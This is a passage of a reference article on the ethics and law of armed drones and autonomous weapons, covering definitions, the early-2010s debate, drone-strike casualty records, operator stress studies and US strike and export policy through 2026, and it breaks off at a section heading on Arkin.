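# Armed drones and autonomous swarms: the ethics debates of the early 2010s and the rules on military AI that followed

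## Drones, autonomy and swarms around 2010

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons. Around 2010, a crew on the ground, sometimes on another continent, flew it by remote control, chose the target and fired. An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Between about 2007 and 2015, philosophers, roboticists, lawyers and campaigners argued about both, often together, and much of what they argued has since become part of military directives, company policies and diplomacy. The main diplomatic forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states meet in Geneva to restrict particular weapons. In November 2026 its members agreed to start work on an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the name used in the United Nations talks.

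### Drones, autonomous weapons and swarms

Around 2010, "drone" mostly meant the American Predator or its larger successor, the Reaper. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes such aircraft as remotely piloted, with fairly little automation and a person in control of every use of weapons. Complaints about the Predator are therefore about whom people chose to kill with it, on what evidence, and in which country.

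With an autonomous weapon system, the human decision comes earlier and is more general. A commander releases the weapon against a class of targets, such as enemy radars, in some area and for some length of time. Sensors and software then select which radar it strikes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, stresses in a position paper that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where (ICRC, 2026).

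That definition is the most widely shared, but people still dispute it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find it in documents from the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. They accept it as a starting point but object that it is far too broad, since it includes even landmines. In 2017 the British defence ministry used a narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Whether autonomous weapons "already exist" therefore depends heavily on the definition used.

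A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate by exchanging information or reacting to one another, without a human steering each one. It may carry only cameras, and if it is armed, either a human or the machines may pick the targets. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report written with a Harvard law clinic, describes a US test in August 2012 in which one operator commanded a group of uncrewed aircraft with a laptop and a military radio. The designers had intelligence gathering in mind, but Human Rights Watch was uneasy because many experts doubted that one person could effectively oversee dozens or hundreds of aircraft if they were ever armed.

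Early critics tended not to distinguish between drones, autonomy and swarms. Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, credited the Human Rights Watch report with separating autonomous weapons from drones by the human's position in the "loop".

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The Reaper works this way. Its sensors may help the crew find and follow a vehicle, but someone on the ground must fire each missile.

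With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The usual example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has mounted on ships since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. Its software checks whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path ends at the ship and whether its speed is within a set range. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an operator normally controls the gun directly, and switches to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person could track. Human Rights Watch, however, quotes the robotics author Peter Singer, who wrote that the operator of the Phalanx's land version has half a second to overrule the machine, and thought few would dare to.

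When humans are out of the loop, they have no role after activating the weapon. Israel's Harpy, for example, is a small explosive aircraft that flies to a set area, searches until it detects a hostile radar signal and dives into the source. Its operators know what kind of target it will hit, but not which one.

*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting. In 50 of them, the software only advised a human, who decided whether to fire. Another 49, mainly defences against incoming projectiles, could engage targets without an operator's direct involvement. The institute could not establish whether 31 others engaged autonomously, and nearly all the rest were unarmed.

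The loop terms are useful but imprecise. One weapon can fall under all of them. The South Korean firm DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun to do everything by itself, then built in all three modes after prospective buyers asked for safeguards. The company says every customer has set it to wait for a human. Scharre and Horowitz add that the label is uninformative unless one names the machine's task, since a toaster is as much "out of the loop" as a mine. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, would now drop loop language altogether because he thinks it suggests continuous oversight that even ordinary guided missiles lack. A pilot often cannot call a missile back but did choose its target, and Scharre and Horowitz base their own definition on that choice.

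### Autonomous weapons before the debate

By the common definition, autonomous weapons are decades old. A landmine is the simplest example, since nobody chooses the particular person or vehicle that sets it off. During the Second World War, Bell Laboratories and a laboratory at MIT invented the Mark 56, the first automatic air defence system. In 2017, SIPRI found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries. Two years earlier, Scharre and Horowitz had counted at least 30 countries with defences that had a human-supervised autonomous mode. The American CAPTOR was a tethered torpedo that launched when its sensors detected a submarine nearby.

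Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions, show how hard it is to decide which weapons are autonomous. Lundgren and Wood count them as autonomous under the common definition. Scharre and Horowitz exclude the American HARM missile because of its short flight time. The HARM covers 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, and a crew that fires it without a particular radar in mind will probably waste it. The Harpy attacks the same kind of target, but with a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, it can fly for at least 2.7 hours and search a wide area. The sensors and software of the two weapons need not differ much. The difference is that a person picks the specific radar for the HARM but only the type of target and the area for the Harpy.

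Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher who helped to start the debate, told Ethics & International Affairs (2016) in an interview that people call a technology radically new when they want attention or funding, and nothing new when they want everyone to relax. Older weapons that select their own targets, such as the Phalanx gun on warships, can be used to support either claim. But they do show that critics cannot object only to a machine selecting its target, unless they also condemn every warship with a Phalanx.

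Most of the later argument concerns weapons that would attack people across wide areas where civilians live, with nobody able to intervene. The older systems differ in their targets, where they are used and how much control people have over them. Most strike missiles, aircraft, ships or radars, and the defensive ones protect a ship, vehicle or base whose crew can physically switch them off. The Phalanx at sea can also fire on small attack boats, but the land version engages only incoming projectiles, apparently because a mistake on land is more likely to kill bystanders. The sentry guns that South Korea and Israel have placed along their borders are an exception. They were the only weapons in SIPRI's survey with recognition software designed to detect people, and it could identify a human shape but could not distinguish a soldier from a civilian. In practice, human operators took over once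 the gun had detected someone.

### The rules on going to war and on fighting

Just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may use armed force, separates the decision to go to war (*jus ad bellum*) from conduct once the fighting has begun (*jus in bello*). *Jus ad bellum* covers whether the cause is just and whether other means remain. Either the decision or the conduct can be just when the other is not. The fear that drones make war too easy for governments concerns the decision to go to war, while the fear that a robot will mistake a farmer for a fighter concerns conduct. The tradition also treats some means as evil in themselves, whoever the target is. Sparrow gives poison gas and rape as examples and argues that autonomous weapons belong in the same category.

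International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, sets rules of conduct that bind all sides. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians as such. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the words of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. An attack can therefore kill civilians and still be lawful, and proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on what happened afterwards. The duty of precautions requires attackers to check what the target is, choose means that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts change.

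Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review new weapons and determine whether their use would break the law in some or all circumstances. According to Human Rights Watch, US military lawyers reportedly saw no need to review the Predator, one of the first armed drones, because the surveillance aircraft and its Hellfire missile had already passed separate reviews. ICRC guidance calls for a new review whenever a modification changes what a weapon does. The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, protects civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers, under the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Opponents of autonomous weapons later relied on both phrases.

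### Drone campaigns, military plans and the first critics

Around 2010 the United States used armed drones in its war in Afghanistan and to kill suspected militants in Pakistan, Yemen and, from 2011, Somalia. The number of civilians killed in these strikes was disputed throughout. Metanexus' *Robots at War* records the phrase "decade of the drone" for the period. E-International Relations' *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots*, an essay that sides with the campaign against autonomous weapons, suggests that the killings in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, together with the military robots in Afghanistan and Iraq, may have set off the critical debate, though some of the warnings are older than the drone campaigns.

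Military plans gave critics a reason to connect armed drones with autonomous swarms. The Pentagon was spending about $6 billion a year on unmanned systems. In its roadmap for 2011 to 2036, quoted by Human Rights Watch, it looked forward to "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making". The US Air Force expected humans to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they would supervise the systems. The British defence ministry estimated in 2011 that fully autonomous swarms could be available in 2025. But the Pentagon said that humans would continue to decide whether to use lethal force for the foreseeable future, and the British ministry said it had no current intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention. Human Rights Watch welcomed these assurances but pointed out that they did not rule out a later change of policy.

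The technology was well behind the plans. SIPRI found that as late as 2017, target-recognition software still compared signals with stored templates, a method from the 1970s. The United States, Germany and Britain had all dropped projects for loitering weapons that would attack autonomously, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of controversy over leaving targeting to a machine.

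Few scholars took up the subject. Sparrow came to it from work on robot dogs and robot companions for the elderly, when he noticed how much robotics research the military paid for. A promotional article about a guided weapon, titled "This bomb can think before it acts", made him wonder in what sense that could be true. His 2007 paper asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon deliberately attacked a refugee camp. Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, published a warning to his own profession the same year, and the philosopher Peter Asaro followed in 2008 with a paper on how just a robot war could be. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud had already called for a ban on autonomous "killer robots" in a 2002 paper on the military uses of nanotechnology.

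Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, took the opposite side. He worked out how software might stop a robot from firing when an attack would break the laws of war, first in a technical report that CNAS's bibliography of the debate, *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, dates to 2007, and then in a 2009 book. He thought such machines could one day behave better than soldiers, who get frightened and angry. In 2009, Sparrow, Sharkey, Asaro, Altmann and others founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which called for international talks on limiting military robots.

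### Timeline, 2007 to November 2026

The entries up to May 2014 largely follow the chronology in E-International Relations.

- **February 2007:** Sparrow publishes "Killer Robots" in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*.
- **September 2009:** The new International Committee for Robot Arms Control issues its mission statement.
- **19 November 2012:** Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic publish *Losing Humanity*.
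- **21 November 2012:** The US Department of Defense issues Directive 3000.09, the first national policy on autonomous weapons.
- **April 2013:** A coalition of non-governmental organisations launches the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.
- **May 2013:** Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, calls for a moratorium before the Human Rights Council.
- **November 2013:** The CCW states agree to hold a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons.
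- **May 2014:** Eighty-seven countries take part in that meeting in Geneva.
- **July 2015:** Artificial intelligence experts call for a ban on autonomous weapons.
- **2019:** The CCW states agree that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of force, as Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, notes.
- **2023:** The US Department of Defense updates Directive 3000.09.
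- **21 November 2026:** The CCW states agree to "elaborate" an instrument on LAWS over two years, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

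## Killing from a distance and the record of drone strikes

A Reaper crew in Nevada can kill someone in Pakistan who has no means of harming them. Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher, argued in 2010 that an army fighting a just war has a duty to use drones because they protect its own people. Paul Kahn, a legal scholar at Yale, had argued in 2002 that soldiers who run no risk lose their usual justification for killing. Other critics predicted that governments with drones would use force more readily and that drone crews would come to treat killing as a game. Survey experiments, medical records and counts of the dead provide some evidence on those predictions.

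### Strawser's duty to use drones

Strawser's paper "Moral Predators" starts from what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk. Someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal should not expose them to deadly danger unless the danger helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. For example, a commander whose robot can defuse a bomb should not send a technician to do it by hand. Strawser argues that remotely piloted aircraft take their crews out of danger, and that for some missions they work as well as crewed aircraft and are no more likely to hit the wrong people. He concludes that a military acting justly must use drones for those missions, and that anyone who would rather send a pilot has to give a reason.

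He sees nothing new in the distance itself. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his description of drones as "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving fighters away from their enemies. Anyone who accepts artillery and high-altitude bombers would need a reason other than distance to reject the Predator drone.

However, the principle applies only if the goal is good and the safer method is not unjust and does not make the world worse. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) objects that a duty to keep soldiers out of danger is less compelling when their orders serve an unjust objective. Strawser can agree, since he thinks that nobody should carry out an unjust attack by any means. But his argument then has little bearing on the strikes that people were disputing. Most critics of the campaign in Pakistan doubted that the United States should be killing these people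 at all, whether with drones or piloted aircraft.

The case for drones also depends on what they are compared with. A drone is safer for the crew than a crewed jet with the same missile, and it can watch a target for longer. But the alternative was often an attempt to capture the suspect, or no attack, and a government cannot use the principle of unnecessary risk to choose between these. Strawser's critics also disagree with him about civilians. In a paper on the replies to "Moral Predators", Hall describes the philosopher Jai Galliott's view that drone warfare violates proportionality, properly understood. If Galliott is right, there is no duty to use drones under Strawser's own conditions.

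Those conditions also make the argument depend on a forecast of whether drones will lead to more unjust wars, which would make the world worse. Strawser replies that such wars are speculative while the danger to a pilot is immediate, and that the same worry would count against almost any improvement in weapons. He is more cautious about autonomy. In an interview for UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, he said he knew of no "knock-down principle" against drones but wanted a morally responsible human involved in any decision to strike.

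### Kahn's objection to riskless war

Kahn starts with the old question of why soldiers may kill each other when many are conscripts who have done nothing to deserve death. He answers that each threatens the other, so both act in self-defence, whichever side has the better cause. In Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015), he writes that, figuratively, "it is the willingness to die that creates the license to kill". He adds that this mutual threat is the basis of the combatant's privilege, the legal rule that protects soldiers from prosecution for lawful killing in war.

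In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*, Kahn examined recent American military policy. NATO had bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat. Kahn argued that if one side imposes risk and accepts none, its soldiers can no longer appeal to self-defence, and warfare has to become policing. Police officers may not kill people for belonging to the other side. They need evidence against the individual, stricter rules on the use of force and institutions that check their judgement.

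This argument would also condemn much ordinary warfare. Soldiers may lawfully ambush an enemy, shell him from beyond the range of his guns or bomb his barracks while he sleeps, even if they are in no danger themselves. Kahn could reply that the risk must be mutual between the two sides, not between each pair of fighters. But then a drone crew supporting American infantry in Afghanistan would meet that condition, because the infantry were in danger. His objection applies best where the United States had few or no troops in the fight, as in Pakistan's tribal areas. Even there, al-Qaeda could threaten American civilians, and Kahn himself feared that enemies who could not reach soldiers would turn to terrorism.

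Other philosophers reject his starting point. Jeff McMahan, for instance, argues that people become liable to attack by being responsible for an unjust threat, whether or not their attacker is in danger. On this view, a soldier who stops a massacre from a safe distance does nothing wrong. The Brooklyn Rail similarly observes that drones seem less troubling if the people they kill really were about to carry out ethnic cleansing or a major terrorist attack.

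Kahn's conclusion about policing can be supported without his premise about risk. Ben Emmerson, then the UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, set out the law in a 2013 report that the ICRC includes in its casebook. In an armed conflict, a list of individual military targets is lawful if the intelligence is reliable. Outside armed conflict, human rights law prohibits almost any counter-terrorism operation whose main purpose is to kill. On Emmerson's account, which rules apply depends on whether an armed conflict exists, and the pilot's safety is irrelevant.

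### Whether drones make force easier to use

The most common political objection to drones is that they lower the threshold for using force. Díaz Tejera (2015), in *Drones and targeted killings*, a report for a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, argued that they already had, because an attacker's own personnel face neither injury nor capture. *Humanitarian impact of drones* (2017), a volume from the British campaign group Article 36, warned that the effect would spread as more states and armed groups acquired drones. Both rely on the familiar idea that voters in democracies dislike losing soldiers and punish leaders for it, so leaders who can attack without risking soldiers have one less reason to hold back.

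*The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2015) tested public opinion with an experiment. More than 3,000 Americans, recruited through Amazon's online labour market, Mechanical Turk, each read one of twelve invented news stories about a planned attack in Yemen. The attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Its purpose was to hit terrorists, stop mass killings, punish a state for threatening oil shipments or save a foreign government from violent overthrow. About 300 people read each story and rated the plan on a four-point scale.

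Drones had more support than ground troops for every purpose, and more than crewed aircraft for every purpose except humanitarian intervention. The differences were small. Switching from ground troops to drones changed support by about as much as support differed between women and men. Walsh and Schulzke thought the effect could tip a closely divided public but would not make an unpopular war popular.

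In their later book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), Walsh and Schulzke repeated the test with a single story about al-Qaeda bases, using a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and another 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk. In the representative sample, after adjustment for age, party and other traits, the odds of giving the strongest support were 28% lower for ground troops than for drones. In the online sample, they were 35 to 37% lower. Support for drones was not significantly higher than support for crewed aircraft in either sample. Respondents expected fewer American casualties from an air attack than from ground troops, but they did not think drones were more likely to succeed or to spare civilians. The safety of American troops therefore seems to explain the preference, and decades of air superiority had provided most of that safety before drones arrived.

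Even the small effect may arise partly because people who read that their government is sending drones assume that ground fighting there would be unusually dangerous. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) describes three further experiments that addressed this by leading participants to believe that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. In these experiments, support for the drone attack and the ground attack no longer differed.

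These experiments measure what people think of an attack that their government has announced. The American Civil Liberties Union and a Columbia Law School institute, in *Targeted Killings Through Drone Strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia*, complained of the secrecy that characterized the actual campaigns. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) did not have to persuade the public before each strike in Pakistan, but it did need Pakistan's tolerance, and drones had a clear advantage over ground raids in keeping it. When American commandos raided the village of Angoor Ada in September 2008, Pakistan's government and army protested so strongly that ground raids practically stopped. The drone strikes continued and became more frequent.

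Legislatures can also lose influence. The War Powers Resolution limits a president to 60 days of fighting without congressional approval. In June 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that the air campaign in Libya, which used both crewed aircraft and Predators, did not amount to "hostilities" under that law. It reasoned in part that American forces faced little danger of casualties. This is better evidence of a lower threshold for using force than the surveys are, although the same reasoning would apply to any sufficiently safe way of fighting.

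Uncrewed aircraft may also make it easier for leaders to avoid escalation. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that the expected deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke cite Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun, who expect drones to make small interventions easier and major wars less likely. The record so far fits their prediction about small interventions, but there is too little evidence to judge the one about major wars.

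### Drone crews and the "PlayStation mentality"

Philip Alston, an Australian lawyer who was then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made the best-known prediction about drone crews when he warned that killing from far away, through a screen, might give them a "PlayStation" mentality. The warning appeared in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010), which dealt mainly with states that stretched the law to justify targeted killings. According to Stabroek News' *UN investigator calls for halt to CIA drone killings* (2010), he wanted the CIA to stop its strikes and leave any that were justified to the regular armed forces, which had proper oversight.

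Researchers have measured stress in drone pilots, but not that mentality directly. They have looked especially at post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of all 709 US Air Force drone pilots who served between 2003 and 2011 with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. Psychiatric News (2013) reported that they found no significant difference in diagnoses of PTSD, depression or anxiety.

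In *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) used an anonymous online survey because medical records miss people who avoid doctors. Of the 1,084 operators who took part, 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD, while fewer than 1% of Air Force drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis in their medical records. Earlier research had found rates of 10 to 18% among troops returning from deployment, and about 3.5% of American adults have PTSD in a given year. About half of those invited to take the survey did not respond, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 4.3%. Operators who worked more than 50 hours a week, or had been in the job for over two years, were more likely to meet the criteria.

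*Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) followed 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, including 2,856 drone operators. In that period, 3.26% of the drone operators and 6.87% of the other soldiers had a PTSD diagnosis. After adjusting for combat experience, age and other differences, the study found that the operators' risk of a new diagnosis was 34% lower. They were also 35% less likely to be screened, which may have hidden some cases. The Army mostly uses drones for reconnaissance, so many of these operators never fired a missile.

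In *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) studied 41 Israeli drone operators, most of whom had watched battlefield scenes. The operators' average depression and anxiety scores were well below the level for a diagnosis, but the sample is too small to draw many conclusions about rare disorders.

Mental health diagnoses also vary by crew role. In Air Force medical records from 2003 to 2019, drone pilots had fewer mental health diagnoses than people in other Air Force jobs. The sensor operators and intelligence coordinators working with them had 32% more PTSD diagnoses than people in those other jobs, after adjustment for age and similar factors. Pilots go through stricter selection, and they lose permission to fly if a doctor diagnoses a mental disorder, so they have good reason not to report symptoms. The US defence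 act for fiscal 2026 orders a new study of PTSD, depression and moral injury among drone operators, according to *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, an article from SOAA, an association for special operations troops.

Low rates of PTSD do not refute Alston, because someone who felt nothing when he killed would also have few symptoms, a possibility Nelson and colleagues mention. The causes of the operators' distress are better evidence, since people who thought of their work as a game would hardly be troubled by bystanders' deaths or feel responsible for them. In a 2019 survey of 715 Air Force crew members who had watched at least one traumatic event as it happened, 6.15% met the criteria for PTSD. Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019) lists the predictors, which included the number of events in which bystanders died and a sense of shared responsibility for those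 deaths.

Some crews have nevertheless been reckless. In February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada watched three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan and played down signs that there were children inside. Helicopters then attacked the convoy and killed up to 23 civilians. The American general who investigated blamed poorly functioning command posts and what he called "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the Predator crew. The crew had studied the screen for hours, so the distance had not made them indifferent to what it showed, but they were looking for reasons to attack.

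### What the strikes did to civilians

*Drones, State Terrorism and International Law* contrasts what American officials usually claim, that drones limit collateral damage because they are precise, with critics' complaints about poor intelligence and imprecise strikes. A missile can hit exactly where the crew aims it and still kill the wrong people. Assessing the officials' claim therefore requires knowing who died, which several organisations tried to find out in Pakistan.

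The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London kept the most detailed public record. It drew on press reports, court documents and its own field research for every known strike, and published a range of figures wherever accounts conflicted. New America, a Washington think tank, relied mainly on major news organisations. Emmerson obtained figures from Pakistan's foreign ministry for his 2013 United Nations report on drones. A few weeks later, Pakistan's defence ministry gave the country's senate very different figures. In 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence published official American figures, but only as a total for several countries.

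| Who counted | Strikes covered | Civilians killed | All people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 430 in Pakistan, 2004–2018 | 424–969 | 2,515–4,026 |
| New America | 414 in Pakistan, 2004–2018 | 245–303, and 211–328 of unknown status | 2,366–3,702 |
| Pakistani foreign ministry | At least 330 in Pakistan, 2004–2013 | At least 400, and 200 probable civilians | At least 2,200 |
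| Pakistani defence ministry | 317 in Pakistan, 2008–2013 | 67 | 2,227 |
| US Director of National Intelligence | 473 outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, 2009–2015 | 64–116 | 2,436–2,697 |

The Bureau's low estimates of civilian and total deaths imply that civilians made up about 17% of the dead, and its high estimates imply 24%. The organisations roughly agree on how many people died and disagree mainly about how many of them were civilians.

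Estimates of civilian deaths from drone strikes differ for several reasons. Pakistan kept most foreign journalists out of the tribal areas, so many reports came from anonymous officials who called the dead "militants" within hours of a strike. Militants often sealed off the site, and families buried the bodies quickly. New America put people it could not identify in a separate category, which lowered its count of civilians. The American government had intelligence that outsiders lacked, but it also decided who counted as a civilian. The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The government denied using such a rule when it published its figures in 2016, but it has never released the strike-by-strike data that would allow anyone to check them.

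Signature strikes made identification harder. In an ordinary targeted killing, the crew looks for a particular person on a list, but in a signature strike it attacks people whose names it does not know, because their behaviour matches a pattern that analysts associate with militants. A drone may watch a compound for days while analysts combine the video with intercepted calls and reports from informants. If enough signs match, such as armed men training at a known camp, an official can approve the attack. The CIA came to rely heavily on this method in Pakistan from 2008.

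Attacking unidentified people is not unlawful in itself. Soldiers rarely know the names of the people they shoot at, and the duty of distinction does not require them to. What matters is how strongly the pattern of behaviour suggests that the people are fighters. Armed men in a training camp are strong evidence, but a gathering of armed men in Waziristan is weak evidence because many men there carry rifles. On 17 March 2011, missiles killed around 40 people at a meeting in Datta Khel where tribal elders were discussing a dispute over a chromite mine. American officials insisted that the dead were militants, while residents and Pakistani officials said that most were civilians.

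Datta Khel is one of the cases in *Living Under Drones* (2012), a report by law clinics at Stanford and New York University. The clinics conducted more than 130 interviews, 69 of them with survivors, witnesses and relatives of victims. People described drones circling overhead for much of the day and a constant fear of attack. Some avoided funerals and meetings or kept their children home from school. Rescuers hesitated to approach a bombed house because a second missile sometimes followed the first.

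Interviewees gave detailed accounts of particular strikes and described harm that a death count leaves out, but the interviews could not establish how common these experiences were across Waziristan or how many civilians had died in total. The researchers could not travel freely in the area and met most people in other Pakistani cities. A Pakistani legal group that represented victims helped find many of the interviewees, and Reprieve, a British charity that opposed the strikes, had asked for the research. This does not make the testimony false, but people who supported the strikes, or feared the militants more, were less likely to be interviewed.

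It is even harder to say whether drones killed more civilians than other weapons would have. Larry Lewis, an American military analyst with access to classified records, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 were about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. He suggested better training for drone crews as one remedy. Outsiders cannot check the data, and the two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions, but the finding casts doubt on Strawser's assumption that a drone performs at least as well as a crewed aircraft. Pakistan's own ground offensives in the tribal areas, however, drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes, which the drone campaign did not do.

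Policy made a large difference to how many civilians drone strikes killed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism recorded 128 US strikes in Pakistan in 2010, which killed at least 89 civilians. In 2013 it recorded 27 strikes and between zero and four civilian deaths. The aircraft had hardly changed, but the US government had become more selective about when to fire.

### Rules for strikes and exports

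President Obama's Presidential Policy Guidance of May 2013 set written limits on strikes outside areas of active hostilities, which at the time meant mainly Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan. Officials needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would die or be injured. The target had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be unfeasible. These standards were stricter than the laws of war, which allow some civilian deaths and do not generally require an attempt at capture. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that the president had exempted the CIA's strikes in Pakistan from the requirement of an imminent threat.

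Drone strikes also depended on what a camera could show. In January 2015, a strike near the Afghan border killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, whom al-Qaeda was holding in a compound. The CIA had watched the site for hundreds of hours without learning that they were there. In Kabul in August 2021, a Reaper crew followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours and then killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Military leaders first defended the strike, then admitted it was a mistake.

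Each later president has rewritten the rules. In 2017 President Trump dropped the requirement of an imminent threat and gave commanders more authority to approve strikes. Two years later he revoked an order that required the government to publish yearly death counts for strikes outside war zones. President Biden tightened the policy in 2022 and again required presidential approval for most targets. In February 2025 CBS News reported that the second Trump administration had loosened it again, widening the range of people commanders could attack. Because these rules are internal policy, a president can replace them without Congress, and nobody outside the government can enforce them.

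The boat strikes show how much depends on the legal category a government chooses. On 2 September 2025 the US military attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean that officials said was carrying drugs, and killed eleven people. By the end of the year it had announced about 35 such attacks in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that killed at least 115 people, and the campaign continued in 2026. The administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said the strikes violated human rights law, under which the authorities should stop and arrest smugglers.

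Drones did not carry out all of these attacks. News organisations also identified AC-130 gunships, which have a crew on board. The New York Times reported in January 2026 that the aircraft in the first strike was painted to look like a civilian plane. When the 60-day limit of the War Powers Resolution approached, an administration official argued that it did not apply, because most of the strikes came from uncrewed aircraft and the people on the boats could not endanger Americans. The Obama administration had made a similar argument about Libya. If Kahn is right, the absence of danger should make killing harder to justify, but officials used it to remove a check on the boat strikes.

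Limits on exports have loosened as well. Under the main agreement, the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, members agree to restrict sales of missiles and related technology. It sets a strong presumption against exporting any uncrewed system that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, a class that includes the Reaper. China never joined, and it sold armed drones to several countries that the United States had turned down. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, which became famous in the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, carries too little to reach the threshold. American manufacturers complained that they were losing customers. In 2020 the first Trump administration began to treat slower drones as a less restricted class, and in September 2025 the State Department said it would review sales of large drones much as it does those of crewed aircraft.

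By 2020 armed drones had spread well beyond the United States. Callamard (2020), in her *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, counted at least 102 countries with military drones and about 40 that had armed ones or were buying them. She proposed rules to control their spread and hold governments accountable for their use. She also examined the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad in January 2020 and concluded that, on the evidence the United States had provided, it was unlawful.

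### Why no drone treaty emerged

States discussed armed drones at the United Nations. Christof Heyns, Alston's successor as special rapporteur, told the General Assembly in his 2013 report that drones were here to stay. He did not consider them illegal weapons and thought existing law adequate if states obeyed it, but he feared that drones would make it easier to use lethal force abroad. In his 2014 follow-up report to the Human Rights Council, Emmerson examined individual strikes and asked the governments responsible to explain them. The UN human rights office's *Summary of the Human Rights Council interactive panel discussion of experts* (2014) describes a panel the Council held later that year on the use of armed drones "in compliance with international law" as it already stood.

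This framing left little for a treaty on drones to address. Poison gas and blinding lasers are illegal because of how they injure people. A Hellfire missile causes the same injuries whether it is fired from a drone or a helicopter, and in both cases a person chooses the target and can be held responsible for the choice. The serious disputes were about whom the United States could kill, where, and on what evidence. A ban on drones would have left a government free to carry out the same strikes with crewed jets. A treaty on targeted killing would have addressed the disputes directly, but the states that carried out such killings did not want to negotiate one.

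Interest in drones also grew faster than opposition to them, and each year more countries wanted their own, including some that had criticised the American campaigns. Pakistan, which had sponsored the Human Rights Council's debate, used its own armed drone in 2015. The nearest thing to a general agreement is a joint declaration that the United States drafted in 2016 and more than 50 countries endorsed. It is about a page long, is not binding, and commits those countries to little beyond existing law and responsible exports. China, Russia and Israel, which all make drones, did not endorse it. By then, the campaigners who wanted a new treaty had mostly turned from remotely piloted aircraft to weapons that select their own targets.

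## Whether a machine could follow the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued for autonomous weapons on the grounds that soldiers and drone crews keep breaking the laws of war. A robot that broke them less often would spare civilians, he reasoned, even if it was far from perfect. He cited press reports of the Uruzgan attack of February 2010, in which people made every decision and a Predator crew played down signs that there were children in a convoy. Noel Sharkey and other critics answered that a machine cannot tell who is a civilian or judge how many civilian deaths are too many.

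### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

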